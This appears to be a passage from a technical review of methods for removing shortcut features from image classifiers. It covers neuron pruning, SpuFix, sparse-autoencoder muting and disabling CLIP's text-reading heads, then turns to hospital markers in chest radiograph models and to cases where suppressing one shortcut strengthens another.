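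Switching off units works well only if some units respond to the artifact and to little else. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 for a coloured patch and 2 for a dark lesion. Setting it to zero removes the response to both. Projecting out a direction can instead remove a pattern spread over many units. Units that respond to several features are common, which may be why Pahde and colleagues' directions detected rulers and band-aids in VGG16 better than any single neuron did.

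Setting a unit to zero can shift the scores of clean images, just as plain subtraction of a direction can. Replacing the unit's activation with its average avoids this. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) describes this replacement for the parts of CLIP that carry a misleading attribute, but found no difference between using the average and using zero.

### Soft pruning without knowing the artifact

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider someone who receives a classifier from a third party and has only a few hundred images per class to check it with. The predictions and relevance maps look fine on those images, but the classifier may still respond to an artifact that none of them contains. Explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM) damps whatever the approved images don't use:

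1. Run the approved images through the network and record each unit's activation a_i.
2. Compute c_i = E[a_i²] / (E[a_i²] + λ), where E is the average over the approved images.
3. From then on, multiply the unit's activation by c_i.

With λ = 0.1, a unit whose average squared activation is 9.9 keeps 99% of its strength, and one with an average of 0.001 keeps 1%. The formula comes from a trade-off. In simplified form, Linhardt and colleagues choose each outgoing weight w to minimise

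E[a_i²](w − w_old)² + λw²

The first term keeps the unit's contribution on approved images close to its original value, and the second shrinks the weight. The solution is w = c_i·w_old, which has the same effect as scaling the activation by c_i.

PCA-EGEM applies the same scaling to combinations of units. It uses principal component analysis to rank directions by how much the activations on approved images vary along them, and damps the directions with little variation. It can therefore reduce a patch's effect on units that also respond to lesions, as long as the patch moves the activations in one of those damped directions. Linhardt and colleagues choose the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean validation images by at most 5%.

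They tested the method on ISIC 2019, where coloured patches appeared on only 1.5% of the training images of melanocytic nevi (common moles). Each repair used 700 clean images per class, with images repeated in classes that had fewer. The researchers then pasted a patch onto test images of every class. PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on the patched images by more than 10 percentage points, the largest gain of any method tested, without lowering accuracy on clean images. But the classifier still did worse with patches than without. Fine-tuning on the clean images barely changed accuracy on patched images so, as with dropping affected images, training without patches did not make the network ignore them.

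Using the method doesn't require knowing what the artifact is, but it does require approved images without it. For ISIC, the researchers removed the patched images by hand. Overlooking a few would partly protect the units that respond to patches.

Results elsewhere varied. PCA-EGEM was the most robust method on two of three tasks with the carton watermark, but no method improved accuracy on images with a grey frame, a cue for "mountain bike" that had little effect to begin with. Pruning succeeded most clearly on text. Linhardt and colleagues added a fixed sentence to a quarter of the positive film reviews in a training set. When every test review had the sentence, accuracy was 50% before pruning and 88.8% afterwards. On ordinary reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.1%.

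Soft pruning can also remove useful responses that the classifier doesn't need for the approved images. With 200 approved images per class from CelebA, it made a blond-hair classifier less sensitive to shirt collars. The classifier then found more of the blond people who wore neckties, but fewer of those who wore hats or whose photographs were blurry. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the classifier had relied on weaker cues, such as make-up, when the hair was hard to see. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where they work, lists avoiding "collateral damage" to useful neurons as a future aim in *Pruning Clever-Hans strategies*.

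### SpuFix

SpuFix corrects one class score at a time and leaves the others alone. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, start from the activations φ_j(x) that the last layer receives. Multiplying each by its weight for class k shows how much each unit adds to that class's score. They apply principal component analysis to these contributions over the training images of the class, which splits the score into parts:

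f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

Each α_l is the contribution of one combination of units. For "hummingbird", one combination responds to bird feeders. Once a person has marked such combinations as misleading, the repaired score is

f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0)

where the sum runs over the marked combinations. If the feeder adds 4 points to the "hummingbird" score, SpuFix subtracts 4. If it lowers the score by 1, SpuFix does nothing.

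Labelling all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 13 hours. One person looked at ten combinations per class, and a second checked those marked as misleading, which left 322 misleading combinations in 233 classes. To apply the repair to another network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's contributions that varies most closely with α_l over the training images. This needs no new labels or retraining.

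To measure the effect, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 images for each of 100 misleading cues. Each image shows the cue without the object, for example a feeder without a hummingbird. The AUC in the table is the probability that the classifier assigns a higher class probability to an image of the object than to one showing only the cue.

| Network | AUC before | AUC after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
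|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny malicious changes | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ViT-L, pretrained with CLIP | 0.912 | 0.914 | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The large gain for the ResNet-50 in the first row partly reflects how the researchers built the test. They found the cues in this network and chose the test images from those with the highest α_l in it, and SpuFix subtracts the same α_l. The smaller gains in the other networks are a better guide to how well SpuFix works. Most of the examples the researchers describe, such as feeders, graffiti and water jets, are parts of the scene, not artifacts.

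### Muting units in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given image, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Because few are nonzero at once, each number tends to represent one recognisable feature, which makes these numbers better candidates for switching off than ordinary neurons.

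*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, conference paper, April 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before a classifier's last layer. The method switches off (sets to zero) the 1% of autoencoder units with the highest correlation to the artifact label. The unchanged last layer then classifies the reconstructed activations. The table compares the worst-group accuracy (in percent) of this method with that of last-layer retraining (DFR), using 25 or 200 labelled images per group.

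| Dataset and network | No repair | DFR, 25 | Muting, 25 | DFR, 200 | Muting, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 20.6 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 66.1 | 58.9 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 58.4 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 50.3 |

Muting has the clearest advantage when labels are scarce, because it only ranks units and doesn't fit a new classifier. It even worked without any labelled malignant images, which avoids the empty-group problem, since malignant lesions with patches are so rare. With 25 benign images with patches and 25 without, ResNet-50 reached 74.3% worst-group accuracy on ISIC. Results for the older AlexNet are weaker, perhaps because the autoencoder separated the shortcut less cleanly.

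Accuracy stayed roughly level until more than 70% of the units were switched off. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that the shortcut and the core features are well separated, but it could also mean that many of the units have very little effect.

Other work gives mixed evidence on whether switching off a single feature reduces a network's reliance on a shortcut. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that switching off a "graffiti" feature behind the class "freight car" made a network rely less on graffiti, with little loss of accuracy. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), however, suppressing individual features in an aircraft classifier never changed its predictions. Blurring the parts of the image where those features were active had a much larger effect, so other features probably carried the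 same evidence. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that only 10–15% of the features in CLIP's deeper layers were steerable, though these were enough for a strong defence against misleading text.

### Disabling the heads that read text

Many CLIP models use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and keeps a vector for each square, plus a summary vector for the whole image. Components called attention heads copy information between these vectors. CLIP then uses the summary vector to compute the vector it compares with captions.

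Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, found that a few heads in the second half of the network carry written text into the summary vector. They choose which ones to switch off as follows:

1. Add text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contain little other text.
2. Score each head by the share of its attention to the image squares that falls on the text.
3. Starting with the highest score, set a head's contribution to the summary vector to zero, and keep it off if accuracy improves on images with a wrong class name written on them.
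4. Stop before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point, or once ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

This switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, depending on the model. In the table, the first three columns of figures give accuracy on images from 100 ImageNet classes, with a wrong class name added to each image. The last two give accuracy at matching a picture of a word to the right entry in a short list.

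| Model | No repair | Heads off | Text blurred | Reading words, before | Reading words, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG (largest) | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% |

The repair also worked on photographs with real handwritten notes. On one set of 1,000, ViT-L's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 71.0%. In every model, blurring the text that a detector finds worked better than switching off heads, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points. But blurring requires running the detector on every new image, while the edited model needs no extra computation.

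Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model for skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, adding misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off the heads raised accuracy on the images with text to 81.4% and slightly improved accuracy on the original images. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes finding such heads with minimal labels and turning their attention down, which recovered up to 46.9 points.

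Switching off these heads also removes the model's ability to read, so Hufe and colleagues advise against using the edited models where reading text is useful. Filtering text out of the training data has a similar drawback, but switching off heads is easier to undo, because one can keep the original model for tasks that involve reading.

It is less clear how much the repair helps against watermarks. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B was also more active on ordinary ImageNet images with watermarks or copyright tags, so it does respond to real artifacts. But the tests used readable, misleading words, and if the network recognises a watermark by its appearance rather than by reading it, other heads may carry that information.

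Even readable text has other routes through the network. With the heads switched off, the largest model still matched more than half of the words correctly. The text also remains in the vectors for the individual squares. Many systems that answer questions about images use those vectors directly, so the repair may not protect them. Repairs that change only the squares showing the artifact have the reverse problem. Wang and Lu replaced those squares' vectors in a vision transformer but left the summary vector unchanged, so anything the heads had already copied into it could still affect the prediction.

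## Hospital tokens and text markers in chest radiograph classifiers

The hospital marker in the earlier radiograph examples was hypothetical, but real radiographs have several kinds of marker. Technicians place a small metal token, such as the letter R, at the edge of the image to show which side of the body is which. Many images also have text burned into the pixels that names the machine, operator, hospital or patient. On images from portable scanners, this text is often "AP Portable", where AP means the X-rays passed from front to back. Staff use portable scanners for patients too ill to walk or stand, so these words tend to appear on images of sicker people.

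A token that has nothing to do with illness can still predict disease, because its style and position can identify the hospital, and some hospitals have far more patients with a given disease than others.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, and the labels there also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

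A network trained to identify the hospital system an image came from was correct on 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. Relevance maps highlighted the corners of the images and the metal tokens.

The researchers then trained a pneumonia classifier on Mount Sinai and NIH images together.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, pooled | 0.931 |
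| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled AUC is higher than either hospital's own because knowing the hospital is enough to rank most of the pooled pairs correctly. Each pair has one image with pneumonia and one without, and in about 73% of pairs the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs show, gives an AUC of 0.861.

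The classifier did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't mean it was worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana. The pooled figure of 0.931 was misleadingly high. The Indiana figure is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with no errors on 6,254 portable images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

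### COVID-19 and the perfect shortcut

Early COVID-19 classifiers had a more extreme version of the problem. Researchers often took all the images of infected patients from one collection and all the others from another, so a network could classify every training image correctly by recognising its collection. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data and tested them on held-out images from the same collections and on images from other hospitals. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, reports that accuracy fell by half on the outside images. The team audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, so the drop was not the result of one unlucky training run.

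Relevance maps highlighted side markers, image corners and the diaphragm, in addition to the lungs or instead of them. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a second dataset, with images from a single region, which they expected to contain fewer misleading cues. These networks did similarly badly on images from outside the dataset.

Janizek told the Allen School that the usual fixes do not work when the source and the diagnosis match perfectly, because two of the four combinations of source and diagnosis are then empty. At least one such model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether anyone used it for patient care.

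### Painting over text and cropping the borders

Less extreme cases leave more options, but medical evidence for those options has been slow to accumulate. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) noted in *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* that researchers had mostly used bias-reduction tools outside medicine.

The simplest repair is to erase the markers. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, present AutoQC, a free program that detects and inpaints text and other annotations. They developed and tested it with images from 39 centres in seven countries. It removed every annotation from 88.5% of the test images, and another 8.9% had none, so it fully cleaned about 97% of the images that had annotations. The remaining 3% would matter most if they came mainly from one hospital, because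 a leftover marker would then still identify it. In 0.47% of images, AutoQC misclassified jewellery or metal on clothing as an annotation and painted over part of the lungs.

Selby and colleagues tested the effect of removing text on networks that identify the projection (the direction of the X-rays), not on disease classifiers. A network trained on the original images did significantly worse when the text was removed. A network trained on images without the text did well whether the text in the test images was inpainted or covered with black boxes. Erasing text from training images can therefore stop a network from depending on it, at least when the text gives the correct label, as "AP" does here.

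Cropping is less likely to damage the lung area of an image, but it does little to hide where the image came from. AutoQC cropped 57.2% of 7,556 images, and the researchers found no bad crops. Dack and Dai (2025) cropped much more tightly in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*. They took 100,000 images from each of four public collections: NIH, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Spain. They cropped each image to the edges of the lungs and put black patches over both top corners, where markers most often appear.

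A ResNet-50 still identified which collection an image came from with an F1 score of 99.28%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The F1 score combines the share of a collection's images that the network correctly identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. Larger patches lowered the score only to 99.15%.

### Keeping only the lungs

A stricter repair blacks out everything except the lungs. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021), Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues did this with 2,678 radiographs from eight sources. The best F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.83 for COVID-19 and from 0.91 to 0.89 for other kinds of pneumonia. The researchers suspect classifiers trained on whole images had been using the "AP Portable" text.

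Masking also made the source harder to identify, lowering the F1 score from 0.93 to 0.78. But the score was still 0.91 for the source that supplied most of the healthy images, so the classifier could have used that source as a sign of health. Dack and Dai kept the heart as well as the lungs and scored 98.96% at identifying the collection. They had about 150 times as many images, which may have helped their network learn subtler traces of the collection.

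Teixeira and colleagues also trained on COVID-19 images from one source and tested on images from others, and the average F1 score was 0.74. They used only masked images in this test, so the result doesn't show whether masking helped.

Masking may lower performance partly because it removes real evidence. An enlarged heart lies between the lungs, and a tight mask can cut off the space around them, where an effusion collects. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on differently masked versions of 93,203 PadChest images and tested the networks on whole NIH images. The table gives the AUC on the NIH images for three kinds of training image.

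| Condition | Whole image | Rectangle around the lungs | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Effusion | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Pneumonia | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Training on the lungs alone lowered the AUC for every condition except pneumothorax. Some of that loss may come from the test, because those networks had not been trained on whole images. Training on the rectangle lowered the AUC less, probably because the rectangle includes the heart and the edges of the lungs.

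The whole-image networks also used shortcuts. On PadChest, they did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs were visible. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks on images with the whole rectangle blacked out. These still had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia on PadChest, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and projection. On NIH images, their AUC for pneumonia was 0.52, close to guessing.

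A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs removed found only 2 of 35 conditions, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. Most of what the networks used was therefore probably not evidence a doctor would accept.

### Balancing the hospitals

If each hospital has the same share of pneumonia patients, the token no longer predicts the diagnosis, even though it is still in the image. Zech and colleagues tested this with five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

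| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced set gave the lowest AUC at the two training hospitals and the highest in Indiana. The Indiana figures have wide, overlapping confidence intervals, but the pattern is the same in both directions.

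Balancing real collections can require discarding a lot of data. Matching Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate while keeping every NIH image with pneumonia would mean discarding about 108,000 of the 110,767 NIH images without it. Reweighting, as in Group DRO, avoids that loss. Balancing hospitals also does not remove differences within a hospital, such as those between Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department.

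### Adding more hospitals

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on more hospitals dilutes any one hospital's marker. They used the same four public collections as Dack and Dai, treating each as one hospital. They trained one classifier on a single hospital and another on that hospital plus a second, then tested both classifiers on both hospitals. They divided the patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital.

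Adding images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses (43%), even though that hospital was also in the test. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose on the groups that a model using a hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell on the others. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of training images the same, the share of combinations that got worse rose to 51%.

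Adding training data from a second hospital almost always helped classifiers detect enlarged hearts, which are easier to recognise, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. Balancing the data from the two hospitals often helped, but in some cases it gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on one hospital's data or on both without balancing.

Zech and colleagues had more encouraging results with a classifier trained on two hospital systems. Its AUC in Indiana was 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for classifiers trained on one system. Adding hospitals to the training data can thus improve how well a classifier reads lungs and still introduce a shortcut. A newer network design doesn't solve the problem either. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven designs on each of the four collections and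 found that performance dropped substantially on the other three.

### Traces of the hospital without its markers

Zech and colleagues found that tokens were not necessary for recognising an NIH image. They divided the network's last feature map into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. But activations in late layers also depend on distant parts of the image, so some of those regions may have responded to a token elsewhere.

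Dack and Dai avoided this uncertainty by removing pixels before the network saw them. They also gave all images the same size and file format and standardised the brightness of each. Their further tests on the ResNet-50 suggest what remained:

| What the network received | F1 score for naming the collection |
|---|---|
| Cropped image, top corners covered | 99.28% |
| The same, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 93.67% |
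| The same, with square pieces shuffled | 97.81% |
| The same, with all pixels shuffled | 62.52% |
| Outlines of organs and bones only | 88.62% |

Shuffling every pixel removes all shapes and textures, leaving only the mix of light and dark, yet the score was still far above chance. Contrast and image processing are likely causes. The network also did well on tiny images, so fine detail isn't essential. The outlines suggest that positioning and framing differ between datasets. For example, the left lung fills 16.8% of the average PadChest image but only 12.2% of the average CheXpert image.

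Randomly changing brightness and texture during training lowered the score by only about one point, so simple augmentation is unlikely to hide an image's source. Some of the remaining differences may also reflect real differences between patients, which a repair should preserve.

Compton and colleagues found that networks trained only to detect disease often had activations that perfectly separated hospitals, including hospitals absent from their training data. A network that can recognise the hospital does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease, but the information is available whenever it helps lower the loss.

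Pedersen and colleagues give a recent example from one hospital. In their PadChest training set, pneumothorax appeared on 0.64% of images from one manufacturer's scanners and 0.08% of images from another's. A linear classifier on MedCLIP had an AUC of 0.875 overall, but 0.801 and 0.852 on the two manufacturers' images separately. As with Zech and colleagues' pooled test, the higher overall AUC suggests that the classifier used the images' source, though one manufacturer had only four positive test images. That manufacturer's images also have an "R" marker, and Pedersen and colleagues could not determine whether the marker or the scanner's noise was responsible.

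### Symbols that reveal the diagnosis

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, asked whether learning from radiologists' reports instead of labels makes a network less dependent on markers. They assigned a symbol to each of five conditions and stamped symbols on 90% of the MIMIC-CXR training images. The symbols matched the patient's conditions nine times out of ten, and in the remaining cases the image got the symbols of the conditions the patient did not have.

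They trained one ResNet-50 on the labels and another, as in CLIP, to match images with their reports. They then trained both further on a random 1% of CheXpert's training images, without symbols. The test used 234 CheXpert images that three radiologists had labelled. In one version of the test, each condition's symbol appeared only on images of patients with the condition, and in another only on images of patients without it. The table gives the average AUC after the further training.

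| Original training | No symbols in test | Symbol on patients with the condition | Symbol on patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, no symbols | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Reports, no symbols | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| Labels, with symbols | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports, with symbols | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

With an AUC of 0.012, the label-trained network ranked almost every patient with a misleading symbol above almost every patient who had the condition. Clean images had barely changed its behaviour. The report-trained network recovered much better, but its AUC of 0.648 was well below the 0.819 of the same kind of network trained without symbols.

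The report-trained network still learned the shortcut, and its AUC with misleading symbols was only 0.165 before the further training. It unlearned the shortcut more easily than the label-trained network, but part of that advantage may come from the set-up. Palepu and Beam gave the report-trained network a new final layer for the further training, whereas the label-trained network kept one already fitted to the symbols. Replacing the final layer in both would have been a fairer comparison.

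They suggest that learning from reports helps because the reports don't mention the symbols. Reports may not mention metal tokens either, but they do mention tubes and implanted devices, so learning from them may protect less against those shortcuts. Pedersen and colleagues' results for MedCLIP, which also learned from medical text, are another reason not to rely on this protection.

### What a hospital should ask to see

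The most direct evidence is a test on the hospital's own radiographs and markers. The developer should add the marker to images of patients without the disease, erase it from images of patients who have the disease, and report how many of the classifier's diagnoses change. If the repair erases markers automatically, the hospital should also check how often it misses markers or distorts the lungs in local images.

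Evaluations should report accuracy separately for each scanner and department, along with the number of disease cases in each. A pooled AUC clearly higher than the separate AUCs is a warning sign that the classifier may be using the scanner or department to predict disease. With only 39 cases in the Indiana data, the AUC's confidence interval was 0.14 wide, and halving that width would take roughly four times as many cases.

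A classifier needs to perform well at other hospitals, but good results there don't rule out shortcuts. Zech and colleagues point out that some shortcuts, such as portable scanners and chest tubes, reflect medical practice common everywhere, so a classifier that uses them may still pass an external test. The hospital should therefore also ask for results on portable images alone, and on patients who have not yet been treated.

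It should also ask for the rates of missed cases and false alarms at the threshold it will use. Zech and colleagues' classifiers were badly calibrated at other hospitals, meaning their predicted probabilities did not match how common pneumonia was there. AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Two further tests help show whether the classifier detects the disease itself. When the lungs and heart are blacked out, it should do no better than a model given only the patient's age and sex and the X-ray projection. Its prediction should also change when disease is added to an otherwise unchanged image. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a generative model that edits real radiographs for the second test, although a radiologist needs to check the edits.

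Radiologists should check the test labels too. Rafferty and Rajan show an example in which labelling software marked a report as pneumonia even though the report found no sign of it. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert disagreed with many of them.

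## When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

Erasing the markers from a radiograph leaves the hospital's contrast, framing and scanner noise in the image. A network that used several of these cues can keep using the others, and it may do worse than before when one of those is misleading. Li and colleagues found this with most of the repair methods they tested.

### Cars with two misleading cues

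Each image in UrbanCars shows a car in front of an urban or rural scene, with a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to the car's right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car type in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25%. Only the background fails to match in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and both in 0.25%.

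Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects accuracy on the 0.25%, so Li and colleagues also measured how far accuracy falls below its ordinary level in each of the other cases. The table gives these gaps in percentage points for methods that train without group labels.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
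| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| JTT, one pass | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, two passes | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, one pass | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

CutMix is a general data augmentation method that pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels. It more than halved the object gap but nearly tripled the background gap.

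EIIL, like JTT, uses a briefly trained network to estimate which images break the correlation. After one pass through the data, that network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Stopping after one pass therefore mainly identifies images with misleading backgrounds, while stopping after two gives more weight to the object. Either choice narrowed the gap for one shortcut and widened it for the other.

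Methods that use group labels have the same problem if the labels cover only one cue.

| Method | Labels used | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Background, to choose when to stop | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Subsampling | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
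| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

Subsampling by background keeps about 800 images. The background matches the car in half of them, but the object still matches the car in about 95%, so the object is now the easiest cue to learn. Last-layer retraining widened the gap for the unlabelled cue the least, but it was also the least effective against the labelled cue. With labels for both cues, all three methods narrowed every gap but lowered ordinary accuracy (91.6% at best).

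### Watermark, texture and background on ImageNet

ImageNet has no group labels, so Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with images altered to counter one shortcut at a time. They measured how much accuracy dropped on ImageNet-W, on images repainted in other styles, and on objects with random backgrounds. The carton column shows how much the watermark raised accuracy on cartons.

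| Training images | Watermark | Cartons | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| Random watermarks added | −5.78 | +14 | −69.31 | −5.34 |
| Repainted in other styles | −25.93 | +36 | −63.99 | −5.66 |
| Backgrounds replaced | −25.01 | +36 | −68.41 | −4.67 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −6.18 | +10 | −61.00 | −3.82 |

Adding random watermarks removed most of the loss on ImageNet-W, but the background gap widened by 0.15 points. That is only about six images in a test set of roughly 4,000, and each six-point rise in the carton column is three images. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence of a trade-off. Repainting could plausibly increase reliance on watermarks, because it changes an image's texture but preserves a watermark's outline and can make the watermark stand out more.

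Pretraining on more data also had mixed effects. One vision transformer, pretrained on 3.6 billion images and fitted with a new linear layer, lost 19.8 points on drawings and other renditions of objects, while the same design trained on ImageNet alone lost 50.4. But the pretrained model had a larger background gap, 10.4 points compared with 5.4.

### Last Layer Ensemble

Training one classifier on every kind of altered image can work poorly, because an alteration that counters one shortcut may make another more prominent. Last Layer Ensemble, which Li and colleagues propose, keeps the alterations apart:

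1. Choose an alteration for each known shortcut, such as a random watermark or a new background.
2. Fit a separate last layer to the images with each alteration, and one more to the unaltered images. All of them share the earlier layers.
3. Fit another small classifier to predict which alteration, if any, an image has had.
4. For a new image x, weight each last layer's class scores f_d(x) by the predicted probability of its alteration d:

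f(x) = Σ_d P(d | x) · f_d(x)

If the earlier layers are also being trained, the classifier from step 3 must not update them. Otherwise they would learn to encode the shortcuts more clearly.

On UrbanCars, the method kept all three gaps below 6 points with an ordinary accuracy of 96.7%. On ImageNet, it narrowed every gap compared with standard training. The weighting in step 4 was essential for watermarks. When Li and colleagues averaged the last layers instead, the loss on ImageNet-W grew from 6.2 to 17.8 points. A single last layer trained on all the alterations lost only 6.7 points there, but 66.8 on repainted images. The method also helped a stronger vision transformer that had learned to fill in missing parts of images before being trained on labels. The transformer's watermark loss fell from 4.6 to 2.5 points, and its rise on cartons fell from 24 to 6.

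The method needs a known list of shortcuts and a suitable alteration for each. Its UrbanCars result also depended on validation labels for both cues, which Li and colleagues used to choose when to stop training.

### Adding up the cues

Alavi explains how such trade-offs can arise, using the simplified model that adds up the cues. A cue's strength is log(u / (1 − u)) if it is right with probability u, or the square of its size if every cue always matches the label in training. A repair covers a shortcut by randomising it in the training images, which reduces its weight to zero. The classifier then gets a group right when

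core + helpful uncovered shortcuts − misleading uncovered shortcuts > 0

The left side is the group's margin. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 2, the background 3 and a watermark 1.5. In the noisy version of the model, these cues are right 88%, 95% and 82% of the time. The table shows each group's margin before and after different repairs.

| What misleads | No repair | Watermark covered | Background covered | Both covered |
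|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Background only | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Watermark only | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Where only the background misleads, the watermark keeps the prediction correct, with a margin of 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. Covering the watermark lowers the margin to 2 − 3 = −1, so the prediction becomes wrong. In general, if a shortcut of strength s is covered, a group is no longer classified correctly when the shortcut helped that group and its margin was positive but no greater than s.

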